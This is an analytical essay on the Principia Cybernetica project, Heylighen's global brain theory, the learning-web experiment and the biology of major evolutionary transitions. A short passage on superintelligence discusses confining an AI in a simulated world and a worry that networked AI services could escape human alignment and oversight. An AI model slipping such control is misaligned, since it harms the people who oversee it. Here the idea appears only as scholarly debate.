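Activity seems to have fallen off around 2001. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Changes-Additions 1998-99* lists more than 80 additions and updates in a year, and in 2000 Heylighen wrote that the site changed every week. In spring 2001 the newsletter reported little news, and the editors skipped the next issue. They were busy with a workshop on the global brain, Bollen's doctorate and a 30-hour course that Heylighen taught to philosophy students in Brussels. The contact page, *Editorial Board* (Heylighen, Joslyn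 and Turchin, 1991), last changed in November 2001 and lists the same three editors as in 1990.

The work went on in Brussels under other names. In 1997 the project's office had moved in with the Center Leo Apostel (CLEA), named after a Belgian philosopher who had also wanted to unite scattered knowledge in one world view. Heylighen founded the Evolution, Complexity and Cognition group at the university in 2004 and the Global Brain Institute in 2012. Both were ordinary research groups that published papers and did not try to complete the network of nodes.

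### Knowledge as a model

The philosophy on the site begins with Turchin's idea of knowledge as a model that generates predictions. Heylighen, following Donald Campbell, treats such a model as a substitute for natural selection. For example, an animal that can foresee a deadly fall can avoid jumping. The model must be simpler than the world it represents, so that it can produce predictions before the events occur.

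The project held that people construct their theories rather than mirror reality, and that a theory is true only in the sense that observation confirms its predictions. Two theories that predict the same things can therefore both be accepted. This view explains well why knowledge is useful, but it is less convincing as an account of truth. Most people would say that Julius Caesar either sneezed on the morning of his death or didn't, even if no trace remains and neither statement now predicts anything that anyone could check.

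The theory of transitions depends on the idea of a model, because Turchin's later stages, from associating to science, are stages in making and controlling models. But it doesn't depend on this account of truth. Turchin's example of a dog catching sugar, for instance, holds under any definition of "true".

### Freedom, will and God

The Principia Cybernetica Manifesto describes freedom as a basic property of all things, which natural laws only limit. Turchin defended this view in *Determinism vs. Freedom* (1991), a Principia Cybernetica Web page still marked "Node to be completed". He argued that physics had discarded determinism, and that its most general laws, the conservation laws, limit what can happen without determining what does.

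Two colliding billiard balls illustrate what he meant. Each ball leaves the collision with a speed along the table and a speed across it, which makes four unknown numbers. Conservation of momentum supplies two equations, and conservation of energy supplies a third if no energy is lost. These laws leave one number undetermined, but Newton's mechanics determines it from where the balls touch. Conservation laws leave outcomes undetermined even in a fully deterministic world, so the fact that they do is not evidence of freedom.

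Quantum mechanics is a better argument against determinism. It predicts the probabilities of different results, and most physicists think nothing settles in advance which one will occur. In 1952, however, the American physicist David Bohm published a deterministic version that makes the same predictions for ordinary experiments. By the project's own standard, neither version is wrong, so Turchin was not justified in calling determinism an illusion that experiments had exposed.

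Turchin also thought that free will was quantum unpredictability seen from within. The Manifesto defines a will as whatever agency settles what natural law leaves open. A radium atom decays at an unpredictable moment, so by this definition a will must be involved. Yet half of any large sample of radium-226 decays in about 1,600 years, regardless of what anyone wants. People's choices, by contrast, depend on their reasons, so a definition that covers both cases is of little use for understanding people.

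Joslyn and Turchin's later page *Knowledge and will* (1993) describes will in more everyday terms. In their account, knowledge limits the range of possible actions, and will picks one of them. People can change what they intend, but they can't change what they know just by wishing. This page is also unfinished and still shows typesetting commands where links should be.

The theory of transitions requires only that a controlled system have several possible states and that something select among them, which is a much weaker condition than freedom in Turchin's sense. A chess program picks one of many legal moves, though its code may determine every choice. Evolution can also work without real chance. Programmers often evolve designs on a computer using pseudorandom numbers. Repeating a run from the same starting number produces the same designs, and this repeatability doesn't make them worse.

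The Manifesto describes God as the highest level of control in the universe, related to it as a person's will is to the body. Natural laws and evolution are both expressions of God's will. Principia Cybernetica Web's later *God* (1997), by Turchin, Heylighen and Paul Harrison, makes this belief optional. It says that self-organizing evolution has taken over the role of a creator, and that the choice among atheism, pantheism and agnosticism is more a matter of taste than of logic.

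The later position suits the theory better. Each transition adds a level on top, so the highest level is also the most recent. But natural laws came before every other level on Turchin's list, so a God who acts through them would be both the oldest level and the highest. In his book, Turchin had also ranked science as the highest known level.

The editors also tried to extend the concept of control down to physics. In June 1997 they and researchers at CLEA discussed whether the ordinary physics of visible objects might be a form of control over quantum phenomena. Nobody has identified a goal for such control, so the word would mean only constraint. The theory would then cover all of physics, but it would no longer distinguish goal-directed regulation, as in a thermostat, from constraint, as in a stone wall.

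### Whose consensus?

Joseph Goguen, who had accused the project of a totalitarian ideology, also objected to its search for consensus. He held that all opinions are valuable and that no viewpoint should be privileged. Others, mostly people who stressed the relativity of knowledge, made the same objection. On Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn conceded that the objection was difficult to answer in a few words. They replied that new ideas come from confrontation between opinions, and that people who don't try to agree will keep the opinions they have. The two promised not to impose a consensus, and said that every idea could enter the site somewhere, at least as a discussion node.

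They kept that promise. There were about as many reader comments as nodes the editors had selected, and even the page introducing the editorial board has three comments with "Human Groupthink" in their titles.

But the project later defined consensus more narrowly. In the 1989 proposal, consensus nodes hold ideas common to "the contributors and the Editorial Board". In Heylighen's 2000 account, they are the nodes on which all the editors agree, and there were still only three editors. He listed their shared vision among the reasons for the project's success, though he thought it might also explain why the board never grew. Goguen was therefore right that the site would privilege one viewpoint.

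The confrontation was also weaker than the editors had promised. A critic could comment below a page but could not change it. Heylighen says that feedback helped the editors correct mistakes and find related work. But when several readers misunderstood the same concept, the editors responded with a text that corrected the readers. A reader who rejected the concept could affect the main text only by persuading the three people who had written much of it.

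Goguen's own principle is hard to apply, because someone has to decide what a site's first page says. Wikipedia, which started in January 2001, found a workable compromise. Its articles are supposed to describe the main opposing views and attribute them to the people who hold them, and its editors seek agreement on whether the description is fair. This is close to the 1989 proposal for handling the two meanings of "information". Wikipedia's editors don't have to share a philosophy, but they do have to agree on procedure, which supports the Principia Cybernetica editors' claim that a discussion needs some common ground.

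According to Turchin's law of branching growth, the number of authors should have grown once the project had its controller in 1990, but only the number of readers did. One possible reason, based on Ashby's law, is that three people with other jobs could not respond in enough different ways to what Heylighen called a "constant shower" of proposals. They also never put into use the programs meant to help them choose.

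## The global brain and the social superorganism

Heylighen's group in Brussels devoted much of its later work to the idea of the global brain. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen describes it as the intelligent network that people form together with their computers, their stored knowledge and the links between them. The idea is older than the internet. In the nineteenth century, the British philosopher Herbert Spencer compared society to an organism whose parts depend more on one another as it grows. In 1935, the Belgian bibliographer Paul Otlet imagined a machine that would record everything in the universe and let anyone view any part of the record on a screen at home. The physicist Peter Russell coined the phrase "global brain" in 1982.

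Heylighen thought that such writers had mostly drawn analogies without explaining how or why the system would form. In *The Global Superorganism* (2007), he tried to provide a mechanism.

### Society as a living system

A superorganism is an organism made of organisms, such as an ant colony. Heylighen concedes that people are less closely joined than ants, and compares human society to slime moulds, whose cells can live together or alone. He claims only that it is useful to treat society as if it were an organism.

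Heylighen takes his definition of life from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who called a system autopoietic ("self-producing") if its processes keep making its own components. A cell does this. The definition does not require reproduction, so a childless person also counts as alive. People and their tools likewise make more people and tools. Every country and company depends on others for some of its components, so Heylighen concludes that global society is the only autopoietic social system. Maturana and Varela kept the term for biological organisms.

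He then divides society's work into a metabolism, which processes matter and energy, and a nervous system, which processes information. Mining and harvesting correspond to eating, refineries to digestion, and roads to blood vessels. Reporters and scientists serve as the senses, libraries serve as memory, and governments, voters and markets make decisions. Ronfeldt, in *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, finds this "too organismic" and thinks studying forms of organization would be more productive than looking for organs.

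The most original part of the model is its treatment of the market as a control system, since Powers had reserved control for individuals. Heylighen identifies the market's goal, sensor and means of acting. The goal is to satisfy demand, the price reflects how far supply falls short of demand, and producers act on the price. If shoes become scarce, their price rises, manufacturers make more, and the price falls again, so the supply of shoes is regulated although nobody is in charge.

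This is a good description of how prices work, but the market's goal is less attractive than it sounds. Demand is measured in money, so a hungry person without any adds nothing to it. In Bangladesh in 1974, the loop may have regulated the price of rice well enough, but many people starved. The economist Amartya Sen showed that they could not afford food, although the country had more of it per head that year than in the years just before and after.

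### From falling friction to a nervous system

The argument for a global brain runs as follows:

1. Producers who deliver more with less displace their competitors, so technology steadily reduces friction, meaning whatever slows the movement of goods, people, money and information.
2. Exchange grows, because a distant supplier can now compete with a local one.
3. People and firms specialize. Someone who lives near fruit trees trades fruit for meat, becomes better at growing fruit and gets more customers. Each new product also leaves gaps for others to fill, as when a company extracts medicines from the grape seeds that winemakers throw away.
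4. Specialists lose the ability to do everything else, so they depend on one another. Specialization and dependence reinforce each other, and Heylighen calls the result a metasystem transition.
5. Disturbances travel further. A bad harvest in one country affects factories in a second, the stock market in a third and jobs in a fourth. Epidemics, computer viruses and financial panics also spread faster.
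6. Society therefore needs to gather more information and respond more quickly.
7. The computer network meets this need. It already stores and transmits information, and it will come to learn, solve problems and make decisions.

Heylighen's biological precedent is blood circulation. It brought nutrients to every tissue but also let microbes spread, and white blood cells evolved in response.

The first five steps describe real trends. The move from step 6 to step 7 is the weak point, because needing better control doesn't produce it. Animals whose immune systems failed died out and others replaced them, but there is only one global society. Heylighen answers that selection acts on the parts of the network, since each firm or agency must adapt to those it deals with. But this favours parts that serve their customers, which may not be the parts that protect the whole. A bank can profit from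 a speculative boom and leave others to pay for the crash. Heylighen makes the good outcome conditional on avoiding catastrophes in the short term, and he accepts that governments must correct markets.

He also predicted that hierarchies would flatten. Organizations exist partly because finding and checking a new supplier for every task is expensive. When that cost falls, a hospital can hire an outside cleaning firm, which cleans many hospitals and can afford better equipment. The hospital's managers need only check that the rooms are clean and can leave the methods to the firm. Heylighen credits the cyberneticist Arvid Aulin with the law that a system needs fewer levels of control the more its parts can regulate themselves.

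In support, Heylighen cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he takes to mean that a manager would need at least as much variety as all the subordinates together. He and Joslyn had rejected this strong version of the law on Principia Cybernetica Web. A 2017 study also casts doubt on his hospital example. Veronica Toffolutti and colleagues reported that English hospital trusts with outside cleaners had higher rates of the drug-resistant bacterium MRSA than trusts with their own cleaners. The study does not prove that outsourcing caused the infections, but managers can't see bacteria, so judging whether a room is clean may be harder than Heylighen assumed.

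Heylighen thus used a theory about the growth of new levels of control to predict that organizations would lose levels. The two claims are compatible if one new level forms over the whole world while many below it disappear, but Heylighen had moved far from Turchin's picture of accumulating levels.

### Linked through the network, not the nerves

Turchin expected people to integrate by connecting their nervous systems directly. In Heylighen's model, people need no such connection because they already belong to the superorganism by buying, selling, writing and reading. He describes brain-computer interfaces as a faster way for each person to use the network. For example, someone might think that it is time to go home, and software would find the cheapest cab, send it and pay for it. In Principia Cybernetica's *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain*, he leaves open whether all this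 will produce one "super-being" or many enhanced individuals.

The difference matters for people's freedom to refuse integration. Turchin and Joslyn expected most people to decline it, but in Heylighen's model nearly everyone is already integrated, and he calls global integration "inescapable". He would let hermits and communes live outside as long as they do no harm, but expects few people to give up medicine, security and company. He argues that society's rules create more freedom than they remove, as traffic rules let people drive safely. This is a fair point about traffic rules, but the argument is weaker for someone who objects to the direction society is taking and has no practical way to leave.

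### A web that learns from its users

Heylighen and his assistant Johan Bollen tested part of the idea before most people had used the Web. Web authors place links by hand and miss most of the relevant pages. Bollen and Heylighen wanted links to strengthen with use, as connections between nerve cells do in the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb's theory. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, they planned in 1994 to test this first on single nouns, then on short texts and perhaps finally on the project's own site.

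Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, report the first stage. They gave each of the 150 most frequent English nouns its own page and set the strength of every possible link to a small random value. A visitor saw one noun and the ten nouns with the strongest links from it, chose the one that seemed most closely associated, and moved to that noun's page. A further link called up the next ten. The program then changed the strengths by three rules. Suppose a visitor goes from "mind" to "thought" and then to "idea":

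| Rule | What it strengthens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | A link that a visitor uses, by 1 | mind → thought, thought → idea |
| Transitivity | A shortcut past the middle word, by 0.5 | mind → idea |
| Symmetry | The same link in reverse, by 0.3 | thought → mind, idea → thought |

Transitivity and symmetry propose new links, which then survive only if visitors use them. The experiment ran twice in 1995, and only the second run used symmetry. Each run had roughly 600 participants, an estimate based on requests to the server and an average of ten choices per visit. Here are the five strongest links from "mind" in the second run:

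| At the start | After 600 choices | After 4,200 choices |
|---|---|---|
| table | thought | thought |
| order | idea | idea |
| figure | research | knowledge |
| party | problem | view |
| question | need | education |

The table counts choices made anywhere in the network, so visitors had sorted out this page's links very early. A statistical analysis of the finished network found nine groups of closely linked words that fit intuitive categories such as time, space and society. But the groups contain only 83 of the 150 words, and 29 of these are in a single group about thinking and knowledge. Words with many incoming links drew more visitors and so gained still more links, while the links of less popular words developed little. Bollen and Heylighen called this the attractor effect. Symmetry reduced it by creating links that led out of the popular groups.

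Because the network learned associations its visitors shared, it also learned their stereotypes. It grouped "man" and "boy" with "life" and "health", and "woman" and "girl" with "love", "family" and "bed". Bollen and Heylighen labelled these groups "Vitality" and "Intimacy" without commenting on the division.

*A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models*, a later paper by Bollen and Heylighen, reports a correlation of 0.58 between the two finished networks. On the usual reading, either network accounts for about a third of the variation in the other, so their associations overlap, but far from completely. Part of the difference comes from the symmetry rule, and part may come from chance, since visitors tend to choose from the top of a list and the first lists were random.

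The experiments also never measured what visitors thought, so they could not show that the network matched it. Bollen and Heylighen therefore programmed an artificial visitor with a known set of associations and used it to train 20 networks with 3,000 choices each. The networks' average correlation was 0.79 with one another and 0.82 with the artificial visitor's associations. This shows that the rules can recover the associations of a single consistent visitor. The test does not cover real visitors, who disagree, get bored and click by mistake.

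The plan for the whole Web depended on a change to the Web's basic protocol that was never made. The change would have let one server inform another which pages a reader had visited earlier. The experiment had avoided the problem by keeping all 150 pages in one program on one computer, whose operators could see every choice and set every bonus.

### Passing challenges along

Heylighen's Global Brain Institute began with private money from technology investor Yuri Milner's foundation. Its central theory appears in *Challenge Propagation*, which extends the idea of activity spreading through a network of nerve cells to people and machines. A challenge is anything that prompts an agent to act. A commentary in Athabasca University's *Challenge propagation* stresses that this includes opportunities as well as problems.

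Each agent in the model has its own needs, which vary around a common pattern. An agent handles what it can of a challenge and passes on the rest. For example, a farmer with a broken pump may ask a neighbour who knows nothing about pumps but has a cousin who repairs them. A link grows stronger only if the receiving agent benefits from what arrives. The network succeeds to the extent that all its agents satisfy their needs, so the measure of its intelligence is close to the greatest happiness of the greatest number.

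The new rule improves on the learning web, where a click strengthened a link even if the visitor regretted it. Under this rule, spam should fade away because its recipients gain nothing from it. But the simulation's programmer decides what each agent needs and can see who benefited. In a real network, benefit has to be inferred from behaviour, and people often spend hours on things they later wish they had skipped. The mathematics can show that a network will serve its members well if it has information about what is good for them, but the theory leaves open the harder problem of how to get that information.

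### Superintelligence without a single machine

Many writers on AI expect superintelligence, an artificial system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, to arise once machines can design better machines. The philosopher David Chalmers analysed this argument in 2010 and considered confining such a machine to a simulated world until people knew whether it was safe. In his reply, *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), Heylighen argues that intelligence cannot arise in a closed system, because it grows out of rich interaction with the outside world through senses and action. He therefore expects superhuman intelligence only as a distributed, self-organizing network of people, computers and other technology.

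Heylighen developed the optimistic side in "Return to Eden?", a 2013 article whose abstract appears in the P2P Foundation's *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*. He expects the global brain to deal with all the challenges facing the global superorganism and, within a few decades, to acquire practical versions of the qualities believers ascribe to God, including omniscience, omnipotence and perfect benevolence. He grants that there are many dangers on the way, but calls the scenario "fundamentally optimistic" and offers it as a counterweight to fears of superintelligent robots.

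The argument from interaction correctly rules out an isolated machine, because a mind that can't test its ideas can't correct them. But AI companies connect their machines to the internet and let them run programs, read the results and try again. A machine with enough such connections would meet Heylighen's condition without being spread across humanity. Interaction with the physical world has also mattered less than he expected. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI that had learned mostly from text solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils.

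Heylighen can reply that the intelligence was collective because the text came from millions of people. The knowledge did come from them, but a company can decide how to use a model trained on their writing without asking any of them.

The comparison with a body also weakens his argument. He reports that Spencer saw a basic difference between societies and higher animals. An animal concentrates feeling and thought in a small part of itself and leaves the rest insensitive, whereas in a society they are spread throughout. If society came to resemble an animal with a brain, a few parts would do the thinking for the others. The comparison therefore does not suggest that intelligence will stay spread among everyone.

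The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research reached a conclusion similar to Heylighen's by another route. In a November 2025 talk, he argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as collective, self-regulating systems (*Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, Harvard Gazette, 2025). He considers AI dangerous and unproductive when its makers separate it from people. Heylighen predicts that intelligence will stay distributed, whereas Weyl's version is closer to advice on how to build AI, which people could fail to follow. The evidence supports Weyl's version better.

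### Who steers the network?

In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen writes that no individual, organization or machine controls the global brain. This fits his answer to the charge of totalitarianism, which is that mutual dependence restrains the powerful.

Some people control a great deal of the internet, though nobody controls all of it. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off nearly all the country's internet connections for about five days during mass protests. In 2012 Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw for a week, without telling them, to test whether seeing fewer cheerful or fewer gloomy posts would alter their mood. The effect on what they wrote was tiny. Facebook could run the experiment because it controlled the rules that decide which posts people see.

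Web search is the closest real counterpart to Bollen and Heylighen's experiment. Testimony at an American antitrust trial in 2023 showed that Google uses records of users' clicks to rank its results. In August 2024 the judge ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly, and found that it received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals together. More queries give a search engine more clicks to learn from, which improves its results and attracts still more queries. This is the same attractor effect, among companies instead of words. The Web never learned from its users through its own protocol, so the firms that could record their clicks gained the knowledge in them.

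Heylighen saw that falling friction could create global monopolies. He thought outsourcing would make up for the lost diversity by creating more kinds of supplier. But a new supplier that customers can find only through the monopolist's service depends on the monopolist, even if the two are formally equal.

If Heylighen were right that nobody steers the network, there would be a different danger, which the philosopher Schneider (2024) calls the AI megasystem control problem. She agrees that many people are becoming nodes in a global brain, but worries that separately owned AI services may organize themselves into larger systems that nobody understands and that escape the usual methods of keeping AI aligned with human aims. In the same article, Heylighen defends central government on the grounds that voters can replace it when it fails, whereas nobody can replace the global market. Nobody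 could replace a global brain that no one controls, either.

### The forecasts of 2007

Heylighen expected most of the developments he described to happen within 10 to 20 years, by 2027 at the latest. He said that one failed prediction should prompt more thought, but that several failures would be reason enough to abandon the model.

| Forecast | The situation in 2026 |
|---|---|
| An automated network, for instance in tunnels, delivers goods to city homes | No city has one, and people in vans still deliver most parcels |
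| Computers gain an immune system against viruses | Security software looks for unusual behaviour, but the WannaCry attack of 2017 still hit more than 200,000 computers |
| The Web learns associations from its users | Search engines and recommendation systems do this inside private companies |
| Software infers what a question leaves unsaid, finds an answer and acts on it | AI systems based on language models do this, though not always reliably |
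| Poorer regions soon follow richer ones online | About three-quarters of the world's people use the internet, up from a fifth in 2007, but fewer than four in ten Africans do |
| Society gains better control over its economy | A worldwide financial crisis followed within 18 months, and inflation passed 9 per cent in the United States in 2022 |
| Countries converge on common rules and values | The euro area has grown from 13 to 21 countries, but Britain has left the European Union, and the World Trade Organization has had no working appeals court since 2019 |

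The forecasts about information were much more accurate than those about goods, money and politics, though one of them came true in a way he had not expected. He wrote that a thinking web would not need sophisticated AI programs, because the flow of information among users would organize itself. Instead, large neural networks, which a few companies trained at great expense, made it possible to ask the Web a loosely worded question and get a direct answer.

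In March 2007, shortly before the financial crisis, Heylighen suggested that global communication networks might explain the period's low inflation and surprisingly stable growth. The same article warns that low friction makes speculative booms and busts more dangerous, so the crisis fits one half of his model and contradicts the other. If falling friction strengthens both the feedback that stabilizes an economy and the feedback that destabilizes it, the model needs to predict which will be stronger to be useful for forecasting, but Heylighen relied on new controls evolving in time.

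Heylighen defended the organism analogy by arguing that it yields specific predictions that a general theory of globalization would not, and he named the computer immune system, the automatic distribution network and the learning web. The first has partly come true and the second has not. The third has come true, but he and Bollen had built a small version of it twelve years earlier, so it is better evidence for their engineering than for the analogy. The model does poorly by his own test, although he warned that dates are usually the least reliable part of any forecast.

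Heylighen predicted that the superorganism would be clear enough for everybody to recognize by the middle of the century. On his university page, he describes humanity as already undergoing a metasystem transition toward a global brain. These claims are harder to test than those about parcels and tunnels, because more trade and more computers would be just as compatible with a world of rival states and companies that use the same cables.

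## Comparison with the major transitions in evolution

Evolutionary biologists have a stricter test than Heylighen's for whether separate organisms have become a single organism. The test comes from the theory of major transitions, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published as a book in 1995. Like Turchin, they traced the growth of complexity to a few large steps in which small units joined into bigger ones. But they also asked why the units stop competing once they have joined, a question Turchin had passed over.

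### Eight transitions and two marks

The original list, which *Early evolution without a tree of life* repeats, has eight transitions:

1. Replicating molecules came to live inside compartments, the forerunners of cells.
2. Independent genes joined into chromosomes.
3. DNA and proteins took over from RNA, which had both stored information and driven chemical reactions.
4. Simple cells gave rise to eukaryotes, the complex cells of which animals and plants consist.
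5. Asexual populations gave rise to sexual ones.
6. Single cells gave rise to animals, plants and fungi.
7. Solitary animals formed colonies, such as those of ants, in which most members do not breed.
8. Primate groups became human societies with language.

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry used two criteria to identify major transitions. The first is that units that could once reproduce on their own can afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Mitochondria, for example, can no longer multiply outside a cell as their bacterial ancestors did. The second is a change in how living things store and pass on information, as when people began to teach one another through language. The evolution of wings was useful to birds but meets neither criterion, so it is not a major transition.

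Not every item on the list has both marks. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) reports that critics complained the list lacked unity, citing human society as one example. Language is a new way of passing on information, but its speakers did not merge into a larger individual.

In *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (2015), Szathmáry cut the list to seven. He combined the first two transitions and made sex part of the origin of complex cells, because a mating pair neither becomes part of anything larger nor produces further mating pairs. He added plastids, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis, which descend from bacteria that entered a complex cell long after mitochondria did. He also adopted David Queller's distinction between fraternal transitions, in which similar units stay together and later divide the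 work, and egalitarian ones, in which unlike units each bring something the other lacks. Sharov made nearly the same distinction on the Principia Cybernetica site, between homogeneous and heterogeneous metasystem transitions.

West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, keep only the first mark. They leave out the genetic code, sex and language, and study only the steps that produced a new kind of individual. They require that the members depend on one another so much that they can't reproduce outside the group, and that conflict among them be so slight that the group behaves like a single organism. Cellular slime moulds fail both tests, because their cells can live alone for many generations and some cells exploit the others when they do gather. *Melipona* bees pass the first test but fail the second, because between 5 and 14 per cent of individuals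 compete to become queens, far more than a colony can use.

The American biologist Richard Michod describes the same change as a transfer of fitness. In *The group covariance effect and fitness trade-offs during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2006), he argues that fitness has to move from the lower-level units to the higher-level one. He has worked mostly on volvocine algae, which live in fresh water as single cells or colonies. In some species, small cells beat their whiplike flagella to keep the colony afloat and never reproduce, while large cells produce the next generation. The small cells thus increase the colony's fitness at the expense of their own.

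Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, object to the further claim that colony fitness and cell fitness diverge. A colony's descendants consist of its cells' descendants, so the two must agree if biologists count both over the same period. They propose looking instead for the point at which a group escapes a trade-off that had limited its cells, such as one between surviving and dividing. The dispute is mainly about measurement, and both sides accept that selection must begin to act on the whole.

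### Why the parts threaten the whole

Suppose every cell in a clump spends energy making a sticky material that holds the clump together. A mutant cell that makes none, which biologists call a cheat, still benefits and has more energy left for dividing. If cheats start as one cell in a hundred and multiply 10 per cent faster than the others in each round of division, they are in the majority after 49 rounds. The clump may then fall apart, which harms the cheats too, but a future collapse does not affect selection now.

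Turchin argued correctly that selection favours clumps with a useful structure, but selection also acts among the cells within each clump. Selection among cells is usually faster because cells reproduce more often than clumps do.

The simplest protection against cheats is for every clump to start from one cell, so that all its cells are copies of one another, apart from new mutations. A cheat can still arise by mutation, but any clump it founds consists entirely of cheats and does badly against the others. Competition thus moves from within clumps to between them.

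The evidence fits this well. West and colleagues report that permanent multicellular bodies have evolved only where daughter cells stay together after division, as in animals, fungi, green plants and brown algae. Cells that gather from different places, as slime moulds do, have produced only temporary bodies. An organism that formed from unrelated cells and still had complex organs would be strong evidence against the theory. Turchin's theory makes no prediction this specific.

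### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton explained why kinship reduces conflict. A gene can spread by making its carrier help relatives who carry copies of it. Relatedness, *r*, is roughly the share of genes that two individuals have in common through recent descent. It is 1 within a clone, 1/2 between parent and child or between full siblings, and 1/4 between half-siblings. Hamilton's rule states that selection favours helping when

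*rB* − *C* > 0,

where *C* is the number of offspring the helper gives up and *B* is the number of extra offspring the relative has. If an animal gives up one offspring and its full sister can therefore raise three more, the sum is 1/2 × 3 − 1 = 1/2, and selection favours helping. For a half-sister it is 1/4 × 3 − 1 = −1/4, and selection opposes it.

In a colony, a young animal chooses between breeding and helping its mother to breed. The rule then becomes

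*r*ₕ*B* − *r*ₒ*C* > 0,

where *r*ₕ is its relatedness to the offspring it would help to raise and *r*ₒ its relatedness to its own. Suppose that it could have three offspring alone, or stay and enable its parent to have four more.

| Kind of group | *r*ₕ | *r*ₒ | 4*r*ₕ − 3*r*ₒ | Selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of cells | 1 | 1 | 1 | Staying |
| Family whose mother has one mate for life | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Staying |
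| Family whose mother has a new mate for each offspring | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/2 | Leaving |

In the first two rows, relatedness cancels out, and selection favors helping whenever it produces more offspring in total. The helper's interests then coincide with the group's.

In the third row, selection can favour helping if the benefit is larger. With eight extra half-siblings instead of four, the sum is 1/4 × 8 − 1/2 × 3 = 1/2. But the conflict remains. If the helper could have two more offspring of its own while the group raised three fewer half-siblings, it would gain 2 × 1/2 = 1 and lose 3 × 1/4 = 3/4. Selection would favour this even though the group would have one fewer offspring overall. Among full siblings the loss would be 3/2, and selection would oppose it.

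For this reason, West and colleagues conclude that a greater benefit can't make up for lower relatedness in a major transition, though it can lead organisms to cooperate without becoming a single individual. They report that insect colonies with workers evolved only where queens mated with one male for life or reproduced without sex.

### Policing and a separate germ line

Many honeybee queens now have ten or more mates, a habit that evolved after worker castes did. Policing, in which workers eat eggs laid by other workers, keeps such colonies together. Male bees develop from unfertilized eggs, so a worker can have sons without mating. She is related by 1/2 to her own sons and by 1/4 to the queen's. If the queen has had ten mates, most workers are half-sisters, and a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is only 0.15. She therefore does better to eat other workers' eggs and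 rear the queen's. Nearly all workers do this, so few workers' eggs survive, and selection no longer favours laying them. If the queen had mated with only one male, the average would be 0.375, and workers would gain by letting one another's sons live.

A separate germ line also protects many animals. The germ cells are set apart early in the embryo, and because all other cell lineages die with the body, selection can't improve tumours over generations of animals. The separation may protect genes too. Chase (2014), in *A Fool to Do Your Dirty Work?*, describes an explanation in which body cells do the chemical work that damages DNA so that germ cells can avoid it.

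Biologists disagree about how many of these mechanisms a body needs. *Rapid Transition towards the Division of Labor via Evolution of Developmental Plasticity* reports that some consider genetic identity and the advantage of dividing the work sufficient, while others think that policing or an early germ line is also necessary. Plants support the first view. An oak is a well-organized individual even though it makes its flowers from tissue that may have been growing for a century. But rigid walls hold plant cells in place, so plant tumours can't spread as animal tumours can, and this may partly make up for the lack of an early germ line.

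A similar dispute concerns colonies. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma argues that conflict played almost no part at the origin of any of these transitions, because *r*ₕ and *r*ₒ were equal from the start. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, accepts this for multicellular bodies but not for insect colonies. It makes no difference which cell in a clone reproduces, but a worker is related by 1/2 to her own offspring and usually less closely to a sister's, so workers have conflicting interests over which of them should replace the queen. Bourke adds that multicellular bodies could begin without conflict only because earlier transitions had already resolved conflicts among genes. In most species, for instance, only one parent passes on its mitochondria, which prevents two mitochondrial lineages from competing in the same cell.

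Few of these arrangements involve a controller in Turchin's sense. Szathmáry calls the chromosome a conflict-mediating institution, for example, but it has no goal and responds to nothing. The cell copies the genes on a chromosome together, so no gene can easily multiply at the expense of the rest. A chromosome also helps a primitive cell divide safely. Suppose the cell has two copies each of three essential genes, and each copy goes to one of the two daughters at random. The probability that a given daughter receives all three genes is (3/4)³, or about 42 per cent. If the genes are linked on two copies of one chromosome, the probability is 75 per cent.

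Turchin placed control at the centre of every transition. The biologists' cases suggest that when new individuals form, common interests come first, and elaborate organs of control can evolve afterwards because the parts no longer compete. Michod (2015) lists steps toward multicellularity in which groups form, cells cooperate and groups grow larger before conflict control and specialized germ cells appear. This order doesn't fit Turchin's law of branching growth very well, although a defender could count the earlier cooperation as rudimentary control.

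### The two lists side by side

| Step | Turchin | Maynard Smith and Szathmáry (1995) | Revised list (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life and the first cells | One stage | Three transitions | Two transitions |
| Complex cells | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | No | Yes | Part of the previous step |
| Plastids | No | No | Yes |
| Movement, irritability, complex reflexes, associating and thinking | Five stages | No | No |
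| Multicellular bodies | Yes, but outside his six formulas | Yes | Yes |
| Animal colonies | A metasystem, but a blind alley | Yes | Yes |
| Human society with language | Yes, as culture | Yes | Yes, with reservations |

Turchin's list of metasystem transitions and the biologists' list of major transitions overlap mainly at multicellular bodies and human society. Both include the origin of life, but Turchin treats it as a single chemical stage and says little about how the first cells held together. Most of his stages add control within a single animal. A dog can learn and a hydra hardly can, but each is one individual that reproduces as a whole, so the biologists' theory does not distinguish between them.

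Nerve cells in one organism have a relatedness of 1, while most people have a relatedness close to zero. Under Hamilton's rule, this difference supports Heylighen and Campbell's point that nerve cells share the fate of one organism while people remain rivals. It also explains why Turchin could leave conflict out and still give a reasonable account of nervous systems. A controller over people needs protection against its own members, which Turchin's definition of a metasystem transition does not mention.

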